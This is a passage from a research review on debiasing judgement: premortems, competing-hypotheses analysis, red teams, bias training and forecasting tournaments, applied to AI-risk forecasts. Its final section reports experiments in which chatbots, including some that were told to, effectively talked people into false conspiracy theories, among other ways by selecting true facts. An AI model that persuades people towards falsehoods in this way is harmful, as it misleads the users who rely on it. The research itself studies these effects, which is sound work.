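The largest project on premortems, *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), had less favourable results. People who imagined failing at a prediction or a health goal tended to blame things outside their control, such as the weather. They became less confident but did no more to improve their chances. In Klein's procedure, a manager must revise the plan, but these participants had no one in that role.

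Lower confidence is an improvement only for people who had too much of it. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) proposes judging all such methods by calibration instead. Suppose that two teams' plans each succeed 60% of the time. One team usually gives its plans an 80% chance, for an expected Brier score of:

0.6 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.28

If a premortem lowers one team's estimate to 65%, that team's score improves to 0.24. The other team's estimate is already 60%, which also scores 0.24. If a premortem lowers that estimate to 45%, the score worsens to 0.26.

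Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, cite evidence that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts weren't confident enough. A team running a premortem on a forecast, rather than a plan, needs to consider errors in both directions. If it expects an AI milestone in 2030, it should imagine both that the milestone came in 2027 and that it still hasn't come by 2035.

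### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that fits. His *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls it "a surprisingly effective, proven process". American and British intelligence agencies adopted similar methods after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the false reports of Iraqi weapons, and a 2004 US law requires them.

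An analyst using ACH puts the possible explanations in the columns of a table and the evidence in the rows. She rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), and removes evidence that doesn't help tell the explanations apart. She then adds up only the negative ratings and chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it. Finally, she checks whether her choice depends on a few doubtful items, and lists future events that would support or undermine it.

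Counting only the negative ratings throws away information. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, explanation A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, while explanation B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. B wins, although four of the five items fit A very well. Suppose that each of those four is twice as probable if A is true as if B is, and the last is a third as probable. Together, their likelihood ratio is:

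2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 1/3 ≈ 5.3

If A and B started out equally probable, Bayes' rule makes A more than five times as likely as B.

Mandel and colleagues tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom they chose at random to have ACH training first. The analysts read about a captured man who belonged to one of four invented tribes. They knew the size of each tribe, how common 12 traits were in it, and which traits the man had. Bayes' rule gives the Conda tribe the highest probability, 46%, if the traits are independent. Most of the following results come from Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, which examines the same analysts' written work:

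| | ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 pieces of evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Took account of the tribes' sizes | 12% | 52% |
| Final answer matched their own working | 64% | 100% |
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |

(The 100% covers the 16 analysts whose working was clear enough to check.)

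Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) helped analysts notice evidence and rate the usefulness of each trait much more accurately. But the probabilities they gave were slightly less accurate than the other group's, though that difference could be due to chance. Random answers would have been off by 33 points on average.

Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule to count only the negative ratings, so a defender of ACH could object that this wasn't a test of ACH. But the analysts had half a day's training and written instructions, which is probably as much as many working analysts get. The rule also discards good evidence, so ignoring it was sensible. A better objection is that real intelligence doesn't come with exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that doesn't help with a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. That is plausible, but their experiment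 didn't test it.

Other trials have mostly found no benefit either, though few of them measured accuracy:

- Lehner and Adelman, in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested whether people held on to an early favourite. ACH reduced this among people with no experience of analysis, but not among analysts. There were only 24 participants.
- Martha Whitesmith used a scenario based on the intelligence about Iraq's weapons, and the version of ACH that the UK government teaches. It had no clear effect on confirmation bias or on the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. Her experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.
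- Enide Maegherman and colleagues gave 191 law students a criminal case. Training in ACH did no more than a short explanation of bias to change which evidence they looked for or how guilty they thought the suspect was.
- Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, had 227 Canadian graduates decide whether graffiti was the work of gang members or street artists, using informants of varying reliability. They measured whether people's probabilities were consistent with each other, and ACH made no improvement.

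Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment in which ACH users counted two pieces of evidence separately even though one was a perfect copy of the other. Making the duplication more obvious made the mistake more common. Researchers could make the same mistake with arguments about AI, since several colleagues may be repeating one blog post.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) cites a 2000 paper in which Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, found ACH better than less formal approaches. But a later review of six experiments, co-written by Mandel, concluded that ACH does little or no good overall, may do harm, and shouldn't be compulsory. Mandel worked on several of the unfavourable trials himself, so more trials by other teams would be useful.

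Simple arithmetic helped the British analysts far more than ACH did. Adjusting each person's four probabilities to add up to 100% reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 reduced it to 9. Part of that gain is mechanical, because averaging also pulls random answers away from the extremes. But averaging the analysts' answers also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which didn't happen with random answers. Most of the reduction in error from averaging came from the first three people.

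### Independent red teams

An independent red team consists of people who had no part in a plan or estimate and don't answer to those who did. They may play the enemy in a war game, or work through the same intelligence reports as the original analysts to see whether they reach the same conclusion. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned red teams to real decisions, so the evidence is mostly anecdotes.

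One of the best-known uses of a red team came in the hunt for Osama bin Laden. Before the raid of May 2011, American officials had a red team review the evidence that he was living in a compound in Pakistan. Some of its estimates were as low as 40%, while other analysts were at 80% or more. President Obama ordered the raid despite the red team's doubts, and bin Laden was there. The more confident analysts were therefore closer, since a forecast of 80% has a Brier score of 0.04 and one of 40% has 0.36 (lower scores are better). But a single outcome can't show whether the red team's doubts were reasonable.

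Israel set up a permanent unit to argue against its military intelligence assessments after failing to foresee the war of 1973. The unit still existed when Hamas surprised the country in October 2023. It may have prevented other mistakes in between, but we can't observe how Israel would have done without it.

Medicine has better quantitative evidence for a simpler method, which is to take the majority view of several independent judgments without asking anyone to attack another's opinion. Bang and Frith describe studies in which several doctors independently judged the same possible cancers of the skin or breast. The majority's diagnosis was more accurate than that of the best individual doctor.

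Red teams can also do their job well and change nothing. In 2002 the US military held a huge war game called Millennium Challenge, in which a retired Marine general, Paul Van Riper, commanded the enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger to avoid interception, and sank 16 American warships in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do, because thousands of troops were waiting to practise other things. Van Riper gave up his command in protest, and the restrictions made the rest of the game a poor test of whether the American plan would work.

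The choice of members can determine what a red team concludes. In 1976 the CIA let outside critics, known as Team B, rework its estimates of Soviet military strength. The organisers picked people who already thought the agency was too relaxed. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the actual number was less than half that. When the critics found no sign of a new system for detecting submarines, they suggested that it might exist undetected. The CIA was right to want a challenge, because it had underestimated Soviet missiles before, but a panel that leaned one way could only push the estimate in that direction.

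Leaders can also use a critic to appear open to dissent without changing course. During the Vietnam War, George Ball, a senior State Department official, sincerely opposed sending more troops. James Thomson, who worked in the White House at the time, recalled that colleagues came to treat Ball as the official devil's advocate. This let Ball feel he had spoken up and his colleagues feel they had listened, even as the war escalated. Nemeth's experiments, in which people assigned to argue the other side had less influence than sincere dissenters, suggest that treating Ball as a devil's advocate weakened his influence.

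Even an honest red team with real influence will miss what its members have all learned to overlook. Suppose that an argument has a serious flaw, and each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of spotting it. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

Now suppose that all three trained with the argument's author, and that half of all serious flaws are invisible to people with that training. Each reviewer spots 60% of the others, so still finds 30% overall. The chance that at least one finds the flaw is then:

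0.5 × (1 − 0.4³) ≈ 47%

Adding reviewers from the same background cannot raise a team's chance of finding a serious flaw above 50%. The mix of backgrounds also affects how much a clean report should reassure a reader. Assuming that neither team reports flaws that aren't there, a reader who gave the argument a 40% chance of a serious flaw should lower this to 19% if the mixed team finds nothing, but only to 26% if the similar team finds nothing.

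### Red-teaming a claim about AI timelines

Suppose a forecaster claims that by 31 December 2028, AI agents will be able to complete, without help, 80% of the research tasks that take a skilled engineer a week. She gives this a 60% chance, because agents have steadily improved on shorter tasks and she expects the trend to carry over to longer ones. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

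She recruits five people to attack the claim. Two sincerely expect the milestone after 2030 and one expects it in 2027, to avoid a team that leans one way, as Team B did. The fourth is a statistician with no public view on AI, and the fifth has managed large software projects in another industry. None of them works for her, and they get the same fee whatever they find. Disputes go to a referee whom everyone accepts.

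They see the material in stages:

| Stage | What the attackers see | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The claim and the rules for deciding it | Each privately writes down a probability |
| 2 | Her data and calculations, but not her 60% | Look for mistakes and rerun the trend |
| 3 | Her whole argument | Write objections alone, then imagine that the claim failed, and that it came true in 2027 |
| 4 | Everyone's objections | Agree on the assumption most likely to be wrong, and a test of it |

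They decide the weakest assumption is that progress on short tasks carries over to long ones. To test it, they collect 100 unpublished week-long tasks from several laboratories and give them to the best current agents. The graders don't know which agent did the work or what anyone predicted. If the forecaster's trend is right, the agents should succeed at about 20% of the tasks.

Before anyone runs the test, she writes down how probable each result is if her claim is true and if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives her new estimate:

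| Agents' success rate | Probability if her claim is true | Probability if it is false | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% or more | 50% | 20% | 79% |
| 5% to just under 15% | 35% | 35% | 60% |
| Under 5% | 15% | 45% | 33% |

If the attackers find a mistake in her calculations, she corrects it and recalculates her starting estimate before using the table. The number of objections makes no difference by itself, since a premortem can produce twenty in half an hour. She has two weeks to answer the serious ones in writing, and the referee publishes the objections and her answers together, which makes them harder to ignore.

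The referee also publishes the average of her 60% and the attackers' five private estimates from the first stage. This takes almost no extra work and gives her a baseline for judging the red team. If she does the same for a few dozen claims and the averages score as well as her revised estimates, she can keep the averages and stop the attacks.

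## Can individuals be trained out of bias?

Short courses reduce some errors of judgement, usually by a modest amount, and one has made people better at forecasting real events. There is much less evidence that training helps people who badly want a particular answer.

### Considering the opposite

In the 1979 death-penalty experiment, students rated whichever study agreed with them higher. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tried two ways to prevent this. They asked some students to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite.

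The students who considered the opposite judged the evidence more evenly than those who had only tried to be fair. The same thing happened in a second experiment, where people tested a guess about someone's personality. Asking people to be fair probably does little because most think they already are, whereas considering the opposite gives them something specific to do.

Suppose a lab reports that its new model never lied in 200 tests, and a pessimist objects that the tests were too easy. She should ask whether she would have made the same objection if the model had lied in 40 of them. Sometimes she can reasonably object only to the good result, because passing an easy test is weak evidence of honesty, while failing one is strong evidence of dishonesty. If she can't find a reason like this, she is probably being harder on the result because she dislikes it.

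Later researchers mostly tried the idea on new tasks. One German team asked car dealers and mechanics to value a used car after a customer had suggested a price. Their valuations were about 1,000 marks higher after a high suggestion than after a low one. When the experts first had to say what was wrong with the suggested price, the gap shrank to about 350 marks. In 1995 Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found that the alternative people consider doesn't have to be the exact opposite, as long as it is plausible.

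These experiments show that people become more even-handed or less easily swayed, which isn't always the same as becoming more accurate. For example, if one of two conflicting studies is worse than the other, it is a mistake to rate them equally.

### Games, videos and courses

An American intelligence research agency paid for a more ambitious attempt. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues had people in Pittsburgh either watch a half-hour video about three biases or play a detective game for about an hour. The game led players into each bias, showed them how biased their choices had been, and gave them practice problems with immediate feedback. A second experiment did the same for three other biases. Across both experiments, 481 people finished the laboratory sessions and 388 took another test 8 or 12 weeks later.

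This table gives the fall in bias in standard deviations:

| Training | Right afterwards | 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| First game, all three biases | 1.68 | 1.11 |
| First video, all three biases | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Second game, all three biases | 1.74 | 1.16 |
| Second video, all three biases | 1.75 | 1.07 |
| First game, confirmation bias only | 1.09 | 0.58 |
| First video, confirmation bias only | 0.38 | 0.26 |

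Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already thinks, improved less than the total scores did. Recognising a bias was also a different skill from avoiding it. Right after the first experiment, people who had watched the video recognised biases better than people who had played the game (69 points out of 100 against 59), but they committed more of them.

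The first game taught players to handle three kinds of confirmation-bias problem, and the tests included three more. Eight weeks later, players had improved by 0.65 standard deviations on the kinds they hadn't studied and by only 0.24 on the kinds they had. Morewedge and colleagues take this as a sign that the training carried over to new problems, but it would be strange for training to help most with problems it didn't cover. Everyone in the experiments received some training, so there was no untrained group to show how much people improve just by taking a similar test again.

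Trials with comparison groups have found much smaller effects. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, reviewed 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. Training reduced bias by 0.26 standard deviations on average, so the average trained student would do better than about 60% of untrained ones. This may be an overestimate, because every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods, and journals may have published successes more readily than failures.

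*Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, by members of the team, reports that confirmation bias "proved almost impossible to budge", while overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback. A course may therefore do little to make AI researchers fairer to the other side, but it could make their stated probabilities less overconfident. The paper also reports that games worked better than lectures.

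A whole term of practice may do more. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared 113 students in a critical thinking course with 284 in other philosophy courses. The teacher introduced each reasoning rule with an easy case, got students to commit to the rule, and spent the rest of the term giving them harder cases where they were likely to forget it. Each rule came with a rhyme, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses", a reminder that extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

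The trained students improved by 0.9 to 2.0 standard deviations more than the others on four of the five rules. For example, they became much less willing to continue a failing project because of money already spent. Sixteen months later, they still did better on new questions, with effects of 0.8 to 1.1. But students had chosen their own courses, only 28 of the trained students took the final test, and each rule was tested with one question. None of the rules dealt with the influence of wanting a particular answer.

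There is other evidence that lessons can last. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* describes training that taught high school students how to avoid seeing a cause where there is none. Six months later, the training still helped them on a task with a different setting and content.

### A test the students didn't know about

People may use their training only when they know they are being tested. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, tested business students in Paris without telling them. The school offered them the detective game as free training. In a separate class, they then had to decide whether a racing team should enter a race or withdraw.

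The problem was a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The prize money favoured racing, and a graph of past engine failures showed no clear link with temperature. Only students who compared it with a second graph, of races without failures, could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold.

Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who hadn't. The difference is 13 percentage points, or 19% in relative terms. The paper's abstract gives 29%, which doesn't match these figures. Trained students wrote down fewer arguments for racing, but not clearly more arguments against it.

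The students picked their own training dates, so more careful students may have signed up earlier. Those who had trained scored slightly higher on a test of cognitive reflection. But the effect was at least as large among the 50 students who played within a day before or after the class, and they had less reason to differ from each other. Of the 57 who had trained at least six weeks earlier, 63.2% chose to race, a smaller share than in the untrained group, but chance could explain the gap.

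The right answer, not to race, was also the cautious one, so a student who had merely become more nervous would have done better too. Trained students were less confident, although Sellier and colleagues found that this didn't account for their choices. A second case in which the evidence favoured racing would have been a good check on whether training had only made students more cautious. It would also resemble the dispute about AI more closely, because people there disagree about whether caution is the right answer.

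### The Good Judgment Project

The best evidence that training improves judgement about the real world comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament run by the same intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone, to work alone but see other people's forecasts, or to work in teams. Typical questions were whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011, or whether some country would test a missile by a certain date.

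The training took about 45 minutes. Its most important lesson was to start with a set of similar past cases, called a comparison class, and ask how often the event happened in them. It also taught people to average several estimates, use polls and statistical models, extrapolate from trends, and watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias.

The tournament scored forecasts on Brier's original scale, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no". Scores therefore run from 0 to 2, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.5. These are the second year's average scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question:

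| Forecasters | Brier score | Improvement on the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.39 | |
| Alone, trained | 0.36 | 8% |
| In teams, no training | 0.32 | 18% |
| In teams, trained | 0.28 | 28% |
| Superforecasters, in teams of their own | 0.19 | 51% |

Teams helped more than training did, even though there is evidence that discussion makes like-minded groups more extreme. These teams were trying to improve a score rather than defend a position. They shared news articles and criticised each other's reasons, which most had learned to do constructively. An AI research group that never scores its forecasts lacks the check that a score gave these teams.

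The superforecasters' lead is harder to explain because selection, strong teammates and effort all changed at once. Mellers and colleagues took the best 2% of forecasters from the first year and put them together in elite teams. These superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 on ordinary teams. A 45-minute course is unlikely to turn an average forecaster into a superforecaster.

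*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) followed the forecasting training over four years. The training never took more than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. Trained forecasters still had an advantage at the end of each year. Those who cited a comparison class when explaining their forecasts tended to be more accurate, but those who cited the course's lessons on politics did not. However, the forecasters chose which lessons to use, and they may have used comparison classes mostly on questions where good ones existed.

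People who updated their forecasts on a question more often were more accurate, but having taken part in an earlier year made no clear difference. Practice therefore seems to help when it involves reconsidering the same question. However, people weren't randomly assigned to update more often, and the more motivated forecasters may have been more accurate anyway.

The training didn't help with every question. In September 2011, forecasters had to say whether a deadly confrontation involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. This had happened in about 20% of earlier four-month periods, so the best forecasters started there and went lower as the weeks passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on average and untrained individuals 1.31. A forecaster who gave the event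 a constant probability p would score:

2 × (1 − p)²

So the trained teams did about as badly as someone who had said 15% throughout, and the untrained individuals about as badly as someone who had said 19%. This doesn't show that the training was wrong. If such events happen in one period out of five, a person who says 20% will score badly one time in five and still do better in the long run than a person who says anything else, though it takes many questions to see this.

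### The bias blind spot

Training also has to reach people who don't think they need it, because people tend to think they are less biased than others. This is called the bias blind spot. One reason for it is that people judge others by what they do, but look inward to judge themselves. A researcher who checks her own mind for bias will find reasons for her opinion, but she can't observe the process that selected them.

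Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested more than half of the experts who assess national risks for one European country, along with students of risk policy. Both groups thought they were less biased than average, a tendency called the bias blind spot. The size of a person's blind spot did not predict how prone they were to confirmation bias. Richard West and colleagues (2012) had found that people who did well on tests of thinking did not have smaller blind spots.

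The detective game reduced the bias blind spot in both Pittsburgh and Paris, but the risk analysts and students whose blind spots shrank most after training did not show a larger fall in confirmation bias than the others. So an AI researcher who begins a talk by saying "I'm probably biased here" may sound more trustworthy without being more accurate.

Showing people an example of their own bias may work better. *Drawing Participants' Attention to Their Own Biases Reduces Formation of False Memories* reports an experiment in which 1,026 Americans read true and false political news. Those who first went through a demonstration of their own political bias were less likely to "remember" events that never happened, particularly events that suited their party. The demonstration helped even people who showed no bias during it, so it may have worked partly as a general warning.

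### Explaining how things work

Another popular idea is to ask people with strong opinions to explain, step by step, how a policy would work. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people who tried this realised how little they understood and became more moderate. It would be a convenient way to calm an argument about AI, since one could ask a pessimist exactly how a model would take over, or an optimist exactly how a company would stop it.

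The second half of that finding hasn't held up. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* describes three attempts to replicate it, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. People again said they understood the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their positions were just as extreme as before. People asked instead to give reasons for their view became more committed to it, as earlier research had found.

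People who can't explain how a policy would work, and don't moderate their views when asked to, aren't necessarily reasoning badly. They may support the policy because of its aim, or because they trust someone who understands the details. Similarly, a person who can't explain how a chess program will beat them may still be right to expect to lose. Asking for an explanation is a good way to find gaps in an argument, but the person who finds a gap still has to decide how much it matters.

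### Having to justify oneself

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of research on accountability found that expecting to explain themselves to others could improve people's judgement, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on the circumstances. People think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is more interested in how people reached their answer than in the answer itself.

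These conditions matter because people can satisfy an audience without thinking hard. If they know what the audience believes, they tend to move towards it. If they have already stated a position, they look for ways to defend it. Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger showed both effects in 1989. People who expected to explain their political views to a liberal or a conservative shifted towards the listener's politics. Those who didn't know the listener's politics considered more sides of the issue, but only if they hadn't yet stated their own position.

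Many discussions of AI risk do not meet these conditions. New employees at a safety organisation or a start-up that sells automation know roughly what their colleagues think. Someone who has posted a probability of doom online has already committed to it. It would be better to tell a researcher, before she reads a new argument, that she must explain her assessment to a technically competent reviewer, and to withhold the reviewer's opinion until she has finished. This resembles the energy-law experiment, where party endorsements made no difference to people who expected to justify their position.

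Thinking more carefully doesn't always improve judgment. In some of the experiments Lerner and Tetlock reviewed, people who were held accountable paid more attention to irrelevant details, apparently because they didn't want to seem to have ignored anything. Morewedge and colleagues also warn that if people don't know how they are biased, a stronger incentive can make them put more effort into the wrong correction.

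Judging people by their process is not always the best way to improve their forecasts. In a 2017 study, Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be held accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. Holding people accountable for accuracy improved their forecasts more than holding them accountable for reasoning, and the gap grew over ten months. Being accountable for reasoning did make people better at sharing what they knew. An organisation can therefore score forecasts about next year's models for accuracy, but it can only judge forecasts about extinction by the reasoning behind them.

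### Does calming down help?

Fear can push people's estimates of a danger up or down, so calming down before judging it may help. Psychologists have studied several ways to calm people, but have rarely checked whether these make their beliefs more accurate.

One technique is reappraisal, which means thinking about a situation differently to change how you feel about it. A reader of Jacob Coxon's resignation thread might treat it as one employee's assessment rather than as news that she is going to die. In 2013, Eran Halperin and colleagues taught some Israelis to reappraise events in the conflict with the Palestinians. Five months later, they still supported conciliatory policies more than people without the training did. That is a striking effect for a short lesson, but nobody can score a policy preference as correct. In a 2010 experiment by Renata Heilman and colleagues, people who reappraised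 their fear or disgust took more risks in a computer game. This helped them because most players of that game are too cautious, but it would have hurt reckless players.

The best evidence that calm improves reasoning comes from decisions about money already spent, where standard theory gives a right answer. Bishop and colleagues cite three experiments in which 15 minutes of mindfulness meditation made people less likely to let past costs affect their decisions, with effects of 0.49 to 0.75 standard deviations. In another experiment they cite, people who reflected on their thoughts and feelings about moving on also did better, by 0.29 standard deviations. These are short-term effects on simple problems, and they don't show that a calmer person estimates danger more accurately.

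Delay also changes what people do. In a 2011 study, Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel had pairs of people divide a sum of money. One person proposed a split, and if the other rejected it, neither got anything. Fewer than 20% accepted a low offer when they answered immediately, but 60% to 80% accepted after waiting about ten minutes. Whether it is better to reject a low offer in anger or accept it after waiting depends on how much money one should give up to punish unfairness. For someone judging a claim about AI, the main advantage of waiting may be the time to check it, and few such claims require an answer the same day.

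Paying people to be accurate has had mixed results. Payment can increase effort and honesty, but people also need a method that works. In the Amsterdam research on wishful thinking, larger bonuses helped mainly when people could count dots. Benjamin Enke and colleagues offered students in Kenya more than a month's income for right answers to standard bias problems. The students spent about 40% longer on the problems but did little or no better. In American surveys, small payments for correct answers have made Democrats and Republicans disagree less about facts, perhaps because some had been giving answers that favored their party instead of saying what they believed.

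Calming down may make people more comfortable without making their estimates more accurate. If fear has raised someone's estimate of a risk above what the evidence supports, calm should improve it. If she has been avoiding a frightening conclusion, calm might help her face it, or it might remove her only reason to look into it. If her estimate was already right, she can feel better without changing it.

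She can check the number directly, whatever her mood. Suppose the thread moves her estimate of catastrophe from 5% to 15%. Her odds have gone from 1:19 to 3:17, which implies a likelihood ratio of:

(3/17) ÷ (1/19) ≈ 3.4

She can then ask whether such a resignation is really 3.4 times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. If she thinks 1.5 is more realistic, her estimate should be about 7%. She can repeat the exercise a few days later. If her ratio has changed and she has learned nothing new, at least one of her answers was wrong, though not necessarily the one she gave while frightened.

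### Experts and unprecedented events

Most of these experiments tested students or volunteers, and expertise doesn't always carry over from one kind of problem to another. Morewedge and colleagues note that weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain but overconfident about general knowledge.

The national risk analysts are the closest match to AI-risk experts, since they estimate the chances of wars, pandemics and other rare disasters. They showed less confirmation bias than the students, even on problems outside their field. Both groups improved by similar amounts after a 15-minute lecture and a group discussion of the racing case, but the analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions. Heerma van Voss and colleagues retested participants in the same session, had no untrained comparison group, and measured answers to reasoning puzzles, not the accuracy of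 risk estimates.

Even a perfectly trained expert would have trouble applying the tournament's most useful lesson, because people disagree about the comparison class for advanced AI. One simple rule for estimating a probability from past cases, which avoids answers of exactly 0% or 100%, is:

(times it happened + 1) / (number of cases + 2)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sceptic compares AI with 50 earlier technologies that people feared would destroy humanity, none of which did. Laplace's rule of succession gives 1/52, or about 2%. A pessimist compares it with 40 species of large animals that met a more intelligent competitor, 30 of which died out, and gets 31/42, or about 74%. The training also recommends averaging, but the simple average of the two estimates is 38%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 19%. The forecasters in the tournament could learn from their scores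 which comparison classes worked. People can't do this for human extinction, so they have to argue about which cases are similar and why.

Training could still help with the shorter-term questions that these arguments partly depend on. To test this, researchers could train a random half of a group of AI experts and score everyone's forecasts on AI questions that resolve within two years. Training improved accuracy by about 0.3 standard deviations in the tournament's third year, and an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size would require about 175 experts in each half.

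## Do conversations with AI systems help or harm judgement?

A researcher who has no training course and nobody willing to argue with her can still test her views by discussing them with a chatbot. In experiments, such conversations have made people's beliefs more accurate in some cases and less accurate in others, depending largely on the model's instructions and its selection of evidence.

Developers have since replaced almost all the models in these experiments, which include OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Findings about how often a model lies or flatters therefore go out of date quickly, but those about how people respond to lies and flattery should last longer.

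### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Corrections usually do little to change the minds of people who believe a conspiracy theory. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) follows up the team's 2024 experiments, in which conversations with AI worked much better. Participants named a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons, and the AI argued against those reasons. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in another, and the effect was still present two months later.

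To find out why, the team ran new experiments with 2,193 Americans, changing one feature at a time. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after:

| Model | Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Standard | 10.9 |
| GPT-4 | Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| GPT-4 | Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| GPT-4 | AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
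| GPT-4 | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| GPT-4 | AI told to use no facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Standard | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Only removing the facts made a large difference. Without them, the model used stories and appeals to feeling instead. The first experiment could have missed differences smaller than about 6 points. The "no facts" instruction also removed sources and reasoning, so it is unclear which mattered most.

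After the standard GPT-5.2 conversation, the average participant still rated their theory 66 out of 100. About 23% of those who had leaned towards believing it ended up leaning the other way. That is a lot for one conversation, but the theories were mostly about subjects like the moon landing, where people have had decades to collect rebuttals, and nobody has as much evidence about superintelligence.

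Conspiracy theories about events that have just happened are a closer comparison. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking to the AI lowered belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated conversation, and by about 6 points more than reading a list of the known facts. Hardly anything was known about Trump's attacker, so the model relied less on facts and more on reminding people how little anyone knew.

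That reminder works against a confident story about a secret plot. On AI futures, it would count against confident forecasts of both doom and safety, but wouldn't help a researcher choose between estimates of 1% and 20%. The evidence that the lesson carried over to later events was mixed. People who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life were less likely to suspect a cover-up of the second one two months later, but the Kirk conversations had no clear effect on beliefs about a church shooting soon afterwards.

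### Talking people into them

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had an AI argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version had about the same effects. Participants thought the AI made stronger arguments when it was promoting the theory, although a fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

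Being somewhat persuaded by a chatbot is therefore little evidence that it is right, and being completely persuaded is slightly better evidence. In the first of these experiments, 16% of people moved at least 40 points towards the AI's position when it argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. If we treat all the theories as false, a shift that large is about 2.3 times (16/7) as likely when the AI is right as when it is wrong. Someone who began at even odds should then be about 70% confident that the AI is right.

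Telling the model to use only accurate arguments reduced the rise in belief to 4.6 points and left the fall at 11.0. Belief still rose because a model can mislead people by selecting true facts. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all promoted conspiracy theories effectively when told to. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points. When the researchers had an AI correct its false claims afterwards, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start, but outside an experiment people may never get such a correction.

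*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of political persuasion, found a similar conflict between persuading people and informing them. It tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Telling a model to use facts and evidence increased its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. For open models, having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies added 2.3 points. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which is widely feared, added only 0.4 points.

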